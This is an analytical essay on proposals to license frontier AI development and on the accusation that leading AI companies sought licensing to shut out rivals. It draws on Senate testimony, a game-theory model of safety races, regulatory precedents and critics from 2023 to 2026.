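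The paper gave several reasons why a deployment license might come too late. Someone can steal a model before its release. Developers use new models internally and let outside workers test them, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also never release a model, and instead use it to invent products to sell.

A development license interferes with research and requires the regulator to judge a model that does not yet exist. The authors recognized that heavy requirements could obstruct safety work. They suggested subsidies to help smaller organizations comply, and they listed regulatory capture and the concentration of power among licensed companies as risks of their proposal.

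The paper also limited licensing to "the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to a potential for large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation appeared inadequate. It discussed the option of exempting every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. By the paper's own account of existing models, none of them needed a license in 2023. The paper is therefore a better argument for preparing a licensing system than for putting one into effect. Preparation is close to what OpenAI was asking for by June.

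### Planes, drugs, banks and reactors

Anderljung and colleagues cited the same four licensed industries as OpenAI's June filing, in the same order: air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. OpenAI's policy staff presumably contributed to both lists. Each comparison supports part of the case for licensing but not the rest.

A manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration agree on a list of requirements for a new type of aircraft and on how to test each one. *Certified Safe* models its plan on this procedure and counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. But engineers know why wings break and can test a wing by loading it until it breaks. Nobody has a complete list of requirements for a safe AI model or a reliable test for each one, and *Certified Safe* includes both gaps among the main obstacles to its plan.

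Clinical trials work because the people who take a drug are the ones it may hurt, so researchers can count how many fall ill. A chatbot might do its worst harm through one user in ten million who wants to build a weapon, and no trial is large enough to include that person. Anyone with a model's weights can also retrain it after approval, whereas a drug stays the same.

A banking license goes to an institution instead of a product. AI regulators could likewise license a developer once, without approving each of its models. But a government can repay depositors when a bank fails, so banking is a poor example of irreversible harm.

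*Nuclear power.* A reactor can do lasting damage before its operator sells any electricity, so the nuclear comparison is the best of the four arguments for licensing development. However, unlike a model, which is a file, a reactor is a large building that runs on a controlled material. The closest equivalent in AI is the data center, which Microsoft wanted governments to license. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their plan assumed advanced models would continue to require large resources. They thought that if millions of people could train one, governments might do better to regulate uses and build defenses. In the transcript of the hearing that Hendrix published, Senator Durbin mentioned another difference. The American government had taken part in nuclear work "from day one", but with AI it would be starting behind the companies.

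US rules on dangerous germs and toxins are a less familiar precedent, but they fit better. Most people who possess the listed agents must register with the government, pass security checks, follow handling rules and admit inspectors. Like a model's weights, a germ is easy to steal and copy, and it can hurt people far from the laboratory. But the list covers agents that scientists already know to be dangerous, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide which models to list before anyone had built them.

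Regulators of drugs and aircraft also learned a great deal from accidents. Congress strengthened drug approval in 1962 after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. Advocates of AI licensing wanted rules in place before the first disaster, which makes sense if the first might be the worst. But lawmakers would then have to write the rules without the kind of record of failures that guided other licensing systems.

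### Why a company might ask to be regulated

Testing takes time and money. If the first company to release a product keeps the customers, a developer that spends an extra six months on tests may lose them to one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues described the result as a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts its safety work because it expects the others to do so. They modeled this as a game between two companies.

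Suppose companies A and B compete for a market worth 100. Each can spend 10 on being careful, or it can rush. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one rushes, it takes 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that rushes also creates a risk of disaster, which costs each of the two companies 15 on average in lawsuits and lost trust. So if A rushes and B is careful, A gets 80 − 15 = 65, and B gets 20 − 10 − 15 = −5.

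| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 40, B 40 | A −5, B 65 |
| A rushes | A 65, B −5 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B each earn 25 more by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful does not help, because each company gains 25 by breaking its promise. A law helps if it prevents rushing or makes the expected penalty for it greater than 25. Each company then earns 20 more than when both rushed, and neither has taken a customer from the other. A company could ask for such a law out of self-interest alone, even if it had no wish to shut anyone out.

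Whether it would do so depends on the numbers. Let *c* be the cost of being careful, *m* the business a company wins by rushing when its rival makes the opposite choice (or avoids losing when its rival rushes too), and *h* the loss that one company's rushing causes to each of them. In the example, *c* = 10, *m* = 30 and *h* = 15. Rushing pays if *m* + *c* > *h*, and both companies do better under a common rule if 2*h* > *c*. A company has this reason to want a law only when

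*c*/2 < *h* < *m* + *c*,

which here means when *h* is between 5 and 40. Above 40, both companies would be careful without a law. Below 5, both prefer the race, however dangerous it is for everyone else. That can easily happen, because *h* counts only the companies' own losses. The public may need a rule most when the companies have least reason to ask for one, unless the people who run them care about more than profit.

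Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic model, where two firms can change their speed at any time and a disaster would end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back, even without regulation, when it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide their progress from each other for a while, which suggests that a reporting requirement, such as registration, could serve some of the same purpose as a license.

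Experiments offer only modest support for the race argument. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which raised the player's own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted safer play when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to take risks after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Companies may behave differently, and the setbacks in this game hurt only the player who took the risk.

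Askell and colleagues admitted that going first may bring no advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. If *m* is zero in the example, being careful is the better choice and there is no race to stop. They also observed that a price war has the same structure. Two sellers would both earn more if neither could undercut the other, but their customers would pay more. Because price cuts help outsiders and unsafe models hurt them, the public should enforce a truce between AI companies only if the danger is real.

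### Supporters outside the companies

On April 19, 2023, four weeks before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, Jason Matheny told a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee, "I think we need a licensing regime". Matheny was the chief executive of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government. He feared that others would steal American models and use them to develop cyber or biological weapons.

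Matheny wanted the government to be able to prohibit tools above a certain size and capability from being "freely shared around the world", and to require security guarantees before anyone deployed them. This would have been harder on open-weight models than anything Altman proposed. Matheny was not enthusiastic about slowing AI development in general. He thought an international pause would be nearly impossible to verify, though he said the strongest argument for one was that American labs needed time to improve their cybersecurity.

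Gary Marcus supported licensing for different reasons. He told the senators that "the big tech company's preferred plan boils down to trust us", and asked why anyone should. He first asked Senator Kennedy for a safety review before widespread deployment, like the FDA's. If a company is going to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted an agency that could recall a product after release.

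In June, *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) proposed requiring a company planning a large release to present a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could ask for more data or further safeguards. A small release for research might need only simple registration.

Marcus based his threshold on the number of users, while Altman and Matheny based theirs on a model's power. His plan would have required a full review for a mediocre chatbot with a hundred million users, but not for a far more capable model that never left the laboratory. This threshold suits the harms he stressed, such as misinformation, bias and bad medical advice, but does little about the theft of models before release. He also wanted licensing and watermarks to support liability by letting courts trace harm to the company responsible.

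Others had similar ideas before the hearing. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reports that a growing number of people were already calling for review before release at the start of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cited an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% supported FDA-style approval for certain AI systems, and a later one that put support at 70%. There was clearly an honest case for licensing independent of OpenAI. But under Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, those who profit from a regulation do best when its other supporters are sincere, so this support is little evidence of the companies' own reasons.

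### What a sincere developer should have asked for

If developers wanted licensing in order to stop a dangerous race, one would expect them to seek these terms:

- a threshold that follows the danger, and so applies to the leading companies' next models before it reaches weaker competitors;
- security requirements during training as well as tests before release;
- coverage of everyone able to build a dangerous model, including open-weight developers, because a careful company that faces one unregulated rival ends up with the −5 in the table;
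- little or no burden on models below the threshold, since restricting harmless models makes nobody safer;
- standards and tests that outsiders control, so that no company can quietly relax them for itself.

Developers who wanted licensing in order to stop the race should also accept other binding rules that would stop it equally well, such as compulsory testing or strict liability, and should consider voluntary promises inadequate.

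A company that wanted a moat would also favor some of these terms, such as coverage of open-weight developers. A company could also want fewer competitors for safety reasons. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed. The two motives lead to different choices only on terms where safety and profit conflict. A company that cared mainly about safety would accept a threshold that covered its own products and spared its weaker rivals. One that wanted a moat would prefer a threshold low enough to cover those rivals, an exemption for the models it already sold, and no rule whose burden fell mostly on the leading companies.

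## The accusation that licensing was a bid to shut out rivals

The suspicion that licensing would protect the leading companies came up at the hearing. After Altman warned Senator Welch about rules that only large companies could afford, Marcus agreed and named another danger, regulatory capture. In the transcript Hendrix published, Marcus described a government that seems to act while "nothing really happens", except that the burden keeps out "the little players".

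Marcus thought that licensing might entrench the leading companies, but he did not accuse Altman of wanting that. Later in the hearing he said that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" to someone sitting so close to him. Most of the people who later took up the accusation were less careful to separate the possible effects of licensing from the motives of those asking for it.

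Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had similar worries. Hawley said federal agencies "usually get captured" by the interests they are supposed to regulate, so he preferred to let people sue. Blumenthal warned that rules can help big companies get bigger and shut out competitors.

Senator Booker asked Altman whether he worried about a few companies controlling the technology. Altman expected many people to develop models but only a small number of companies to work at the leading edge. Booker asked if there was danger in that, and Altman saw "benefits and danger". The benefit, he said, was that there would be fewer companies to watch closely, but there had to be enough to give consumers a choice. Later he told Booker that the number would be small "just because of the resources required".

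Altman predicted a concentrated market but did not ask for a law to create one. Still, an official who accepted his reasoning would have grounds to grant few licenses, since each new licensee is one more company to watch. The safety case for licensing therefore includes a reason to limit the number of competitors, and an agency could act on it even if nobody involved was greedy.

### The Google memo

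On May 4, twelve days before the hearing, the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a memo that became the accusers' best-known piece of evidence. Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, had written it in early April, arguing that his employer was losing its lead to open-source developers. Google employees shared it thousands of times, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, introduced the text as one employee's opinion and said they disagreed with it.

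Sernau's argument was mostly about cost. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a 540-billion-parameter model. He gave much of the credit to low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to retrain a model. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, and retraining a 4,096 by 4,096 table means adjusting about 16.8 million of them. With low-rank adaptation, a developer leaves the table unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin tables. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many.

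Sernau listed the results by date. Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, appeared 16 days after LLaMA leaked. In early April, Berkeley researchers released Koala, which cost $100, and asked people to compare it with ChatGPT. More than half the time, they preferred Koala or had no preference. That figure counts every tie in Koala's favor, and Sernau acknowledged that ChatGPT kept a slight edge. He concluded that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

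Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of its own small models and lead the open-source community, as it had done with the Android operating system. He did not mention regulation, and a company that followed his advice would have had little use for a licensing law.

He also seems to have been wrong about the customers. By August 2026 Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. But the accusation depends on what executives feared in the spring of 2023. The memo shows that at least one experienced engineer at a leading company thought free models would ruin its business, and that many of his colleagues found this worth passing on, but it is not evidence of what anyone at OpenAI believed.

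### From the memo to a motive

Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat*, published the week after the hearing, linked the memo to the testimony by arguing that if the leading companies had no lasting advantage of their own, they needed Congress to create one. Techdirt also disputed Senator Durbin's remark that he could not recall companies pleading for regulation. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight, after a scandal over the company's handling of personal data, and cryptocurrency companies had also asked for rules. Techdirt argued that large companies often welcome regulation once they fear newcomers, because newcomers cannot afford to comply.

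The article quoted Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, as writing that mandatory licenses for training would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Delangue was predicting an effect, whereas Techdirt alleged a motive, writing that the companies likely "really just want" a moat. Techdirt also doubted whether Altman fully recognized the policy implications of his request, and if he did not, he is very unlikely to have been planning a moat.

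Altman replied on Twitter that month that regulatory capture was bad and that the government should regulate only models above a capability threshold. This was consistent with his testimony, but it could not satisfy people who doubted that the threshold would stay high.

The investor Marc Andreessen made the most influential version of the accusation in June, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He borrowed Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, but used Prohibition as his example instead of the Sunday closing laws. In his account, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. He thought that the bootleggers usually win, and cited the Dodd-Frank Act, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. Fortune (2023) reported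 that he repeated the argument in July on a podcast that his firm sponsored.

Andreessen wrote that impugning people's motives was not enough and that their arguments had to be considered on the merits. But he then questioned the motives of the "Baptists", his term for sincere advocates of regulation, because many were paid to study AI risk. If a salary is enough to make someone self-interested, hardly anyone who knows the subject can count as sincere. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of Andreessen's links and found a Stanford report that described many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern.

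In the essay, Andreessen also told readers to ignore the words of people who warn about AI while building and funding it, and to watch their actions. He was accusing these people of vanity, since a dangerous invention makes its inventor important. Vanity is a different motive from wanting to block competitors, and it would lead them to warn about AI whether or not licensing followed.

Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, made a narrower charge in September. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes how he had the audience at a Los Angeles conference shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent. His example was Tropos Networks, a company Benchmark had invested in, whose equipment would have let cities offer free wireless internet downtown. Verizon and Comcast sent lobbyists to the Pennsylvania legislature, which passed bills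 to protect them, and other states followed.

Gurley accused the leading AI companies of disparaging open source "precisely because they know it's their biggest threat". His Pennsylvania story supports this less than he suggested. Verizon and Comcast wanted the state to stop a competitor from selling what they already sold, while Altman had asked for limits on models more powerful than any then on sale, including his own.

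### Why the accusation was plausible

The accusation still deserved an answer because OpenAI sold access to a model that nobody could download, while the free alternatives were improving every week. If a license required $1 million of tests, they would add 10% to the cost of one of Sernau's $10 million projects but would cost 10,000 times as much as a $100 project.

A regulator would not have had to chase thousands of hobbyists, either. Most of their projects were cheap because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. A rule that kept the next Meta from publishing its weights would have stopped most such projects at the source. (Sernau did mention a family of models that the chip company Cerebras had trained from scratch, so the supply did not depend on Meta alone.)

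Licenses also tend to come with conditions that only developers of closed models can meet. A requirement to monitor users, or to switch a model off if an agency revokes its license, could exclude every open-weight model above the threshold, even if the rule sounds neutral.

The accusers could also point to what Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023. He said OpenAI had been wrong to favor open source, because it made no sense to give away an extremely powerful AI. But he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for secrecy as competition.

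Sutskever was explaining why OpenAI kept its own work secret, and a company can keep its work secret without wanting a law against other people's openness. His remark shows that OpenAI's leaders saw openness as a commercial problem two months before Altman asked for licensing. It also fits what Altman later told the Senate, since both men expected the serious dangers to come from future models.

The argument's weak point is the threshold OpenAI proposed. The free models that alarmed Sernau were less capable than GPT-4, and OpenAI wanted to exempt them, so the license would not have stopped LLaMA's descendants in 2023. The accusation is more plausible if OpenAI was thinking a few years ahead, to when open-weight models would reach the threshold, or if it expected Congress to set a lower threshold than the company had proposed.

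### Ng, LeCun and the people they accused

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. A month later, in *Keep Open Source Free!*, Ng (2023) argued that some companies, nonprofits and individuals were exaggerating the risks, and that this gave legislators an excuse to pass rules that would hamper open-source developers.

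Ng also described people with other reasons to restrict open models, including a group in the United States that feared hostile countries would use them for military or economic advantage. He thought this group was mistaken but did not accuse it of protecting a product. By his account, then, open source would have had opponents in Washington even if OpenAI had never called for licensing.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, replied to Ng on X that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which did not fit a theory that large technology companies had invented it. This is a good reply to anyone who says the fear is a corporate fiction. It does little to defend Altman, because a company that seeks regulation to shut out rivals needs sincere people to argue for it, and Hinton may have been one of them.

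At the end of that month, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, wrote in a post quoted by Futurism that Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". LeCun feared that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI, which he called a catastrophe, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023).

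Yann LeCun told researchers who had warned about AI, including Hinton, in a post addressed to them that their warnings gave ammunition to the corporate lobbyists. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he expected regulation of open-source AI to leave a few American and Chinese companies in charge, harming democracy and cultural diversity.

LeCun accused all three men of the same thing, but they had asked for different things:

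- **Altman** had asked for licensing, at first with a new agency to run it. The charge fits his request best, though by June he had limited it to future models.
- **Amodei** had asked for compulsory safety tests and had not used the word "license". But his written testimony would have let Congress apply the tests to "all models", and he had warned about releasing powerful weights. Depending on the details, this could have been harder on Meta than Altman's plan.
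- **Hassabis** fits worst. Google had told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to a new AI department. In an interview with the Guardian that October, Hassabis suggested starting with a body like the United Nations' panel on climate change, which assesses research and licenses nobody, though he thought the world might one day need something like the IAEA.

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. His company's public position supports him. But LeCun was talking about lobbying, much of which companies do in private, so their published proposals cannot settle whether he was right.

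The Decoder defended LeCun against the suspicion that he was merely serving Meta, which gave its models away. It argued that he was respected enough to choose his employer, so his statements presumably reflected his own beliefs. That is a fair point, but it applies equally to Hassabis, and to Hinton before he left Google.

LeCun had also offered an explanation that did not involve greed. In The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" at leading companies, which thought only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. He found this incredibly arrogant. An arrogant person can still be sincere, and might ask for a license because they believe nobody else deserves one, but the result for competitors would be much the same.

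### How critics reused the accusation

The accusation persisted after the licensing proposal faded. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", and the Washington Examiner later quoted him with approval. By then the dispute was mainly about state laws that required disclosure rather than licenses. Amodei answered that the California law his company had supported exempted developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

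LeCun made the accusation again the following month, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used AI to carry out a cyberattack with almost no human help. He accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would put open models at a disadvantage, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*.

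By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all called for regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. It added that those lobbying hardest for regulation had the most to lose from an AI slowdown. That is an argument against the accusation as well as for it, since rules that slow the leaders would hurt them as well as their rivals.

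A second quarrel between Sacks and Amodei began that August over a secondhand claim. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Sacks accused Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily follow.

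Amodei replied that regulation can constrain powerful companies or protect them, depending on its content. He wrote that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to the most advanced models. He also wanted to leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

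Sacks answered that any such agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. He said developers would have to wait for their models to be tested and approved, while China would not accept the same constraints. He thought AI was too powerful to centralize, and disagreed with what he described as Amodei's view that it was too powerful to distribute.

The comparison does not match what Amodei had described, because a DMV licenses every driver and Amodei wanted to exempt most developers. The companies waiting for approval would mostly have been Anthropic and its closest rivals. Sacks may have been right that the agency would slow American companies down. But the more the delays hurt the leading companies, the less plausible it is that one of them wanted the agency for profit, unless it expected its competitors to wait longer.

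Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, defended regulation with the example of restaurants. He conceded that food safety rules probably favor the big chains, but said San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its diners are better off. The example shows that rules can burden small businesses more than large ones without destroying competition. It is weaker evidence about frontier AI, where a new competitor needs far more money than a new restaurant does and losing even one would noticeably affect the market.

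### The cartel charge of September 2026

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that the major AI companies slow down together. Outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, would work inside each company to check that it was keeping its word. Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day. Amodei added that, because of antitrust law, it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled the companies' discussions.

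Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also disputed METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The columnist Erick Erickson developed the argument in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). Competitors who discuss how fast each of them will move risk violating the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, and Erickson thought Amodei wanted the government involved for that reason.

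Unlike a moat, a cartel requires its members to hold back their own products, and it fails if outsiders keep selling. Erickson put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. If the closed companies alone stopped work for four months while open-weight developers continued at the same rate, the gap would disappear. A commercial cartel would therefore need a rule that also bound Meta and other open-weight developers. Without one, a voluntary slowdown by Anthropic and OpenAI would mostly help their rivals.

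Erickson's best evidence was that Amodei's essay did not mention product liability. Audits are a fixed cost, which a large company absorbs easily, while liability grows with the harm a product does and so would cost Anthropic more. But the Washington Examiner had accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" with burdens that included new liability expenses. The two critics were discussing different proposals, so neither is necessarily wrong. Still, if supporting a kind of rule and failing to mention it both count as signs of a company's greed, neither is strong evidence of it.

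Erickson also noted that investors in Anthropic, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had funded much of the movement that wanted AI regulated. This resembles Andreessen's claim that some of the Baptists are bootleggers. The same facts would also fit investors who already feared AI and then backed a company that shared their fears.

Some critics that month did not share Sacks's dislike of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for thinking that no rules were needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, told a Reuters conference that the two companies were pushing something "very dangerous" that would create an oligopoly with control over policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reported that he was an investor in Anthropic and said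 he was proud of it. A moat around Anthropic would presumably have raised the value of his shares, so his objection is harder to dismiss as self-serving, though he had money in other technology companies too.

In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Timothy Carney (2026) objected to the word "capture", arguing that big business has no need to capture rules that it created and has controlled from the start. He called the result "regulatory robbery". The correction is useful because if the companies wrote the rule, the evidence would be in the first draft, whereas capture in its everyday sense happens to a regulator over time and shows up in hiring, lobbying and lenient enforcement. Stigler's theory covers both cases, since he thought that industries have regulation designed for them as well as operated for them.

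Carney's metaphor fits 2023 less well, because two of the people who called for licensing did not run frontier developers. Matheny asked the Senate for it four weeks before Altman did, and Marcus asked for a version of it at the same hearing as Altman.

### The effect of a rule and the reason for wanting it

Nearly all these accusers claimed both that licensing would have kept competitors out of the market and that the developers asked for it in order to keep them out. The claim about effect can be true without the claim about motive, and vice versa.

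| | They asked because they feared AI | They asked in order to block rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing would have blocked rivals** | An honest request that would have harmed competition, as Marcus feared | The moat accusation |
| **Licensing would not have blocked rivals** | A safety rule with little cost to competition | A failed attempt at a moat, which would have raised the leaders' own costs for nothing |

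Accusers often infer developers' motives from the likely effects of regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* recommends "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives because he has so much money at stake, then argues that regulation would likely entrench his company. It may well do so, but that would not show that he supports regulation for financial gain. Drug approval also favors large companies, yet few people conclude that everyone who supports it has a financial stake in one.

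The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about effect requires looking at the license's terms, its cost, and which companies would have had to get one, but not at anyone's sincerity. Lawmakers deciding whether to pass a licensing bill could reasonably consider only its effect, since its supporters' sincerity wouldn't make a bad bill better.

Motive matters for other reasons. Lawmakers should discount the companies' warnings if the companies were exaggerating the danger, but if they were sincere, their fear is some evidence that the danger is real, because they know the technology well. Knowing a company's motive also helps predict how it will behave once a regulator exists and the details are open to negotiation.

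People use "regulatory capture" for both claims, which blurs the distinction between them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define it by its result: industry co-opts a regulatory system so that it puts private welfare above public welfare. They regard industry participation as important to policymaking. By this definition, Altman's testimony could not have been capture, because there was no system yet to co-opt. At most it was an attempt at capture, and calling it that assumes the motive the accusers needed to prove.

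Companies also don't usually pursue regulatory capture by asking for strict rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied capture by large AI companies and governments, and found that the arguments most often used to justify it were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Sacks's warning about queues and China sounds more like these arguments than Amodei's proposals do. People also make these arguments honestly, so the similarity does not make Sacks a tool of industry. But anyone who looks for capture only among those asking for regulation will miss much of it.

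### What the motive claim predicts

Altman's request for a license is itself weak evidence of his motive. Suppose someone starts out thinking that fear and greed are equally likely explanations. Suppose also that a greedy company would ask for a license 80% of the time, and a frightened one 60%. (The numbers are invented.) After hearing the request, the chance that greed explains it is

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%,

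which is hardly more than before. Better evidence would be something that a company seeking a moat would probably do and a frightened one probably would not. If the odds of some later action were 70% for the greedy company and 20% for the frightened one, that action would raise the figure from 57% to 82%. The moat accusation makes three predictions of this more useful kind.

*The terms should weigh more on rivals than safety requires.* Almost any fixed cost is harder on a small company, so an uneven burden is not enough to support the accusation. Stronger evidence would be a term that hurts competitors without making anyone safer, like the Texas truck limit that depended on how many railroad stations a truck served. Exemptions for small companies, which Amodei cited in his defense, are evidence against the accusation, but how strong that evidence is depends on who the real rivals are. A revenue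 threshold spares startups that have little chance of catching up, but not Meta, which Erickson considered the most exposed competitor.

If licensing was a bid to shut out rivals, the belief in danger should have appeared along with the commercial interest. At the hearing, Blumenthal read out a sentence in which Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The date of Altman's first such warning matters more than how alarming it sounds, because a warning written before there was a product to protect cannot have been meant to protect it. A late warning may also be honest. Marcus told the senators that he had turned from technical questions to policy only in February 2023, after Microsoft released a chatbot that misbehaved and then left it on the market. Someone who believed in the danger early may also discover years later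 that the belief is profitable.

*If the accusation is true, a company's support for regulation should fade when a rule would bind the company itself.* Blumenthal had heard many industries say they favored rules, "but not those rules", and in his experience they disliked every rule proposed. He sensed that the witnesses before him were different. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* recalled that oil companies made climate pledges partly because they feared stricter government rules, and kept lobbying against laws they disliked. Its writer accepted that Amodei, at least, might believe his own warnings. A sincere company can object to a badly written bill, but it should then support another that would restrict it about as much.

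## Objections to licensing that do not depend on motive

Several critics opposed licensing for reasons that would hold even if every developer who asked for it were honest. Some thought governments could not enforce it or run it competently. Others feared it would leave a few companies with dangerous power. Most favored an alternative, such as lawsuits or rules about how people use AI.

### Enforcing a license

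Less than four weeks after the hearing, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that a criminal can ignore a licensing law and train a model anyway. They reasoned that a government would have to find unlicensed training runs itself, by making data centers report customers who use a great deal of computing power.

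Such reports catch dangerous models only while those models are expensive to train. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, training an image-recognition program to a given standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They estimated that a developer could train Falcon, then one of the best open-weight language models, for less than $1 million. They based this on running 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, at a rental price of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour. The total is $0.8 million to $2.3 million, so the estimate holds only near the lowest rate, though they noted that bulk buyers usually pay less.

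Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, doubted that monitoring data centers would be enough. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) wrote that people could train a model together by linking their own computers over the internet. The chips that train AI also run video games, and he believed that gamers owned more of this computing capacity than AI developers did. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of "Frontier AI Regulation", who had written that complete enforcement at the chip level would mean policing citizens' use of their personal computers, and that this would be unacceptable.

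Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" before too many people could afford a given model for anyone to police them. The number of years depends on how fast costs fall. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. If the cost of an equally capable model falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches $1 million after

log 100 ÷ log *r* years.

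At the rate for image recognition, *r* is about 1.7 and the answer is eight and a half years. Ball (2025) estimated in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, which gives two years.

Even two years could help, because governments could use the time to secure laboratories and developers could use it to invent better safety tests. Most criminals also could not train a leading model themselves. They would need one that a law-abiding company had published, and a license would bind that company. Anderljung and colleagues had accepted that licensing assumes models are expensive to train, and that it might have to be replaced by other defenses.

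Foreign developers are a harder problem for supporters of licensing. If a developer in a country without licensing can publish a comparable model within four months, the gap Erick Erickson estimated in 2026, American licensing delays the release of such models by only that long.

### The danger of concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor also feared that licensing would leave only a handful of the companies that obeyed it able to build leading models. Thousands of apps would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws. A job applicant might be rejected by every employer because they all screen résumés with the same model. The owners of those models would influence what people may say and what they believe.

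Critics can consistently argue that a licensing law would be impossible to enforce and that it would reduce the number of companies in the industry, since legitimate companies may comply while criminals do not. But each company that escapes the law is also one more competitor, so the two objections partly weaken each other.

Howard took the danger of concentration further, starting from safety advocates' own fears about how powerful AI could become. He wrote that strict rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalled, and could be disastrous if AI became the most powerful technology in history. He argued that general-purpose models, like pens and computers, can always be used for harm, so a regulator who insisted on safety would let the public use the models only through restricted services such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies would keep the full model, which they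 could retrain, study and use to build the next one faster. Everyone else who wanted power would then try to buy, bribe or steal their way to the same access. Howard thought that such large differences in power had historically led to violence and subservience.

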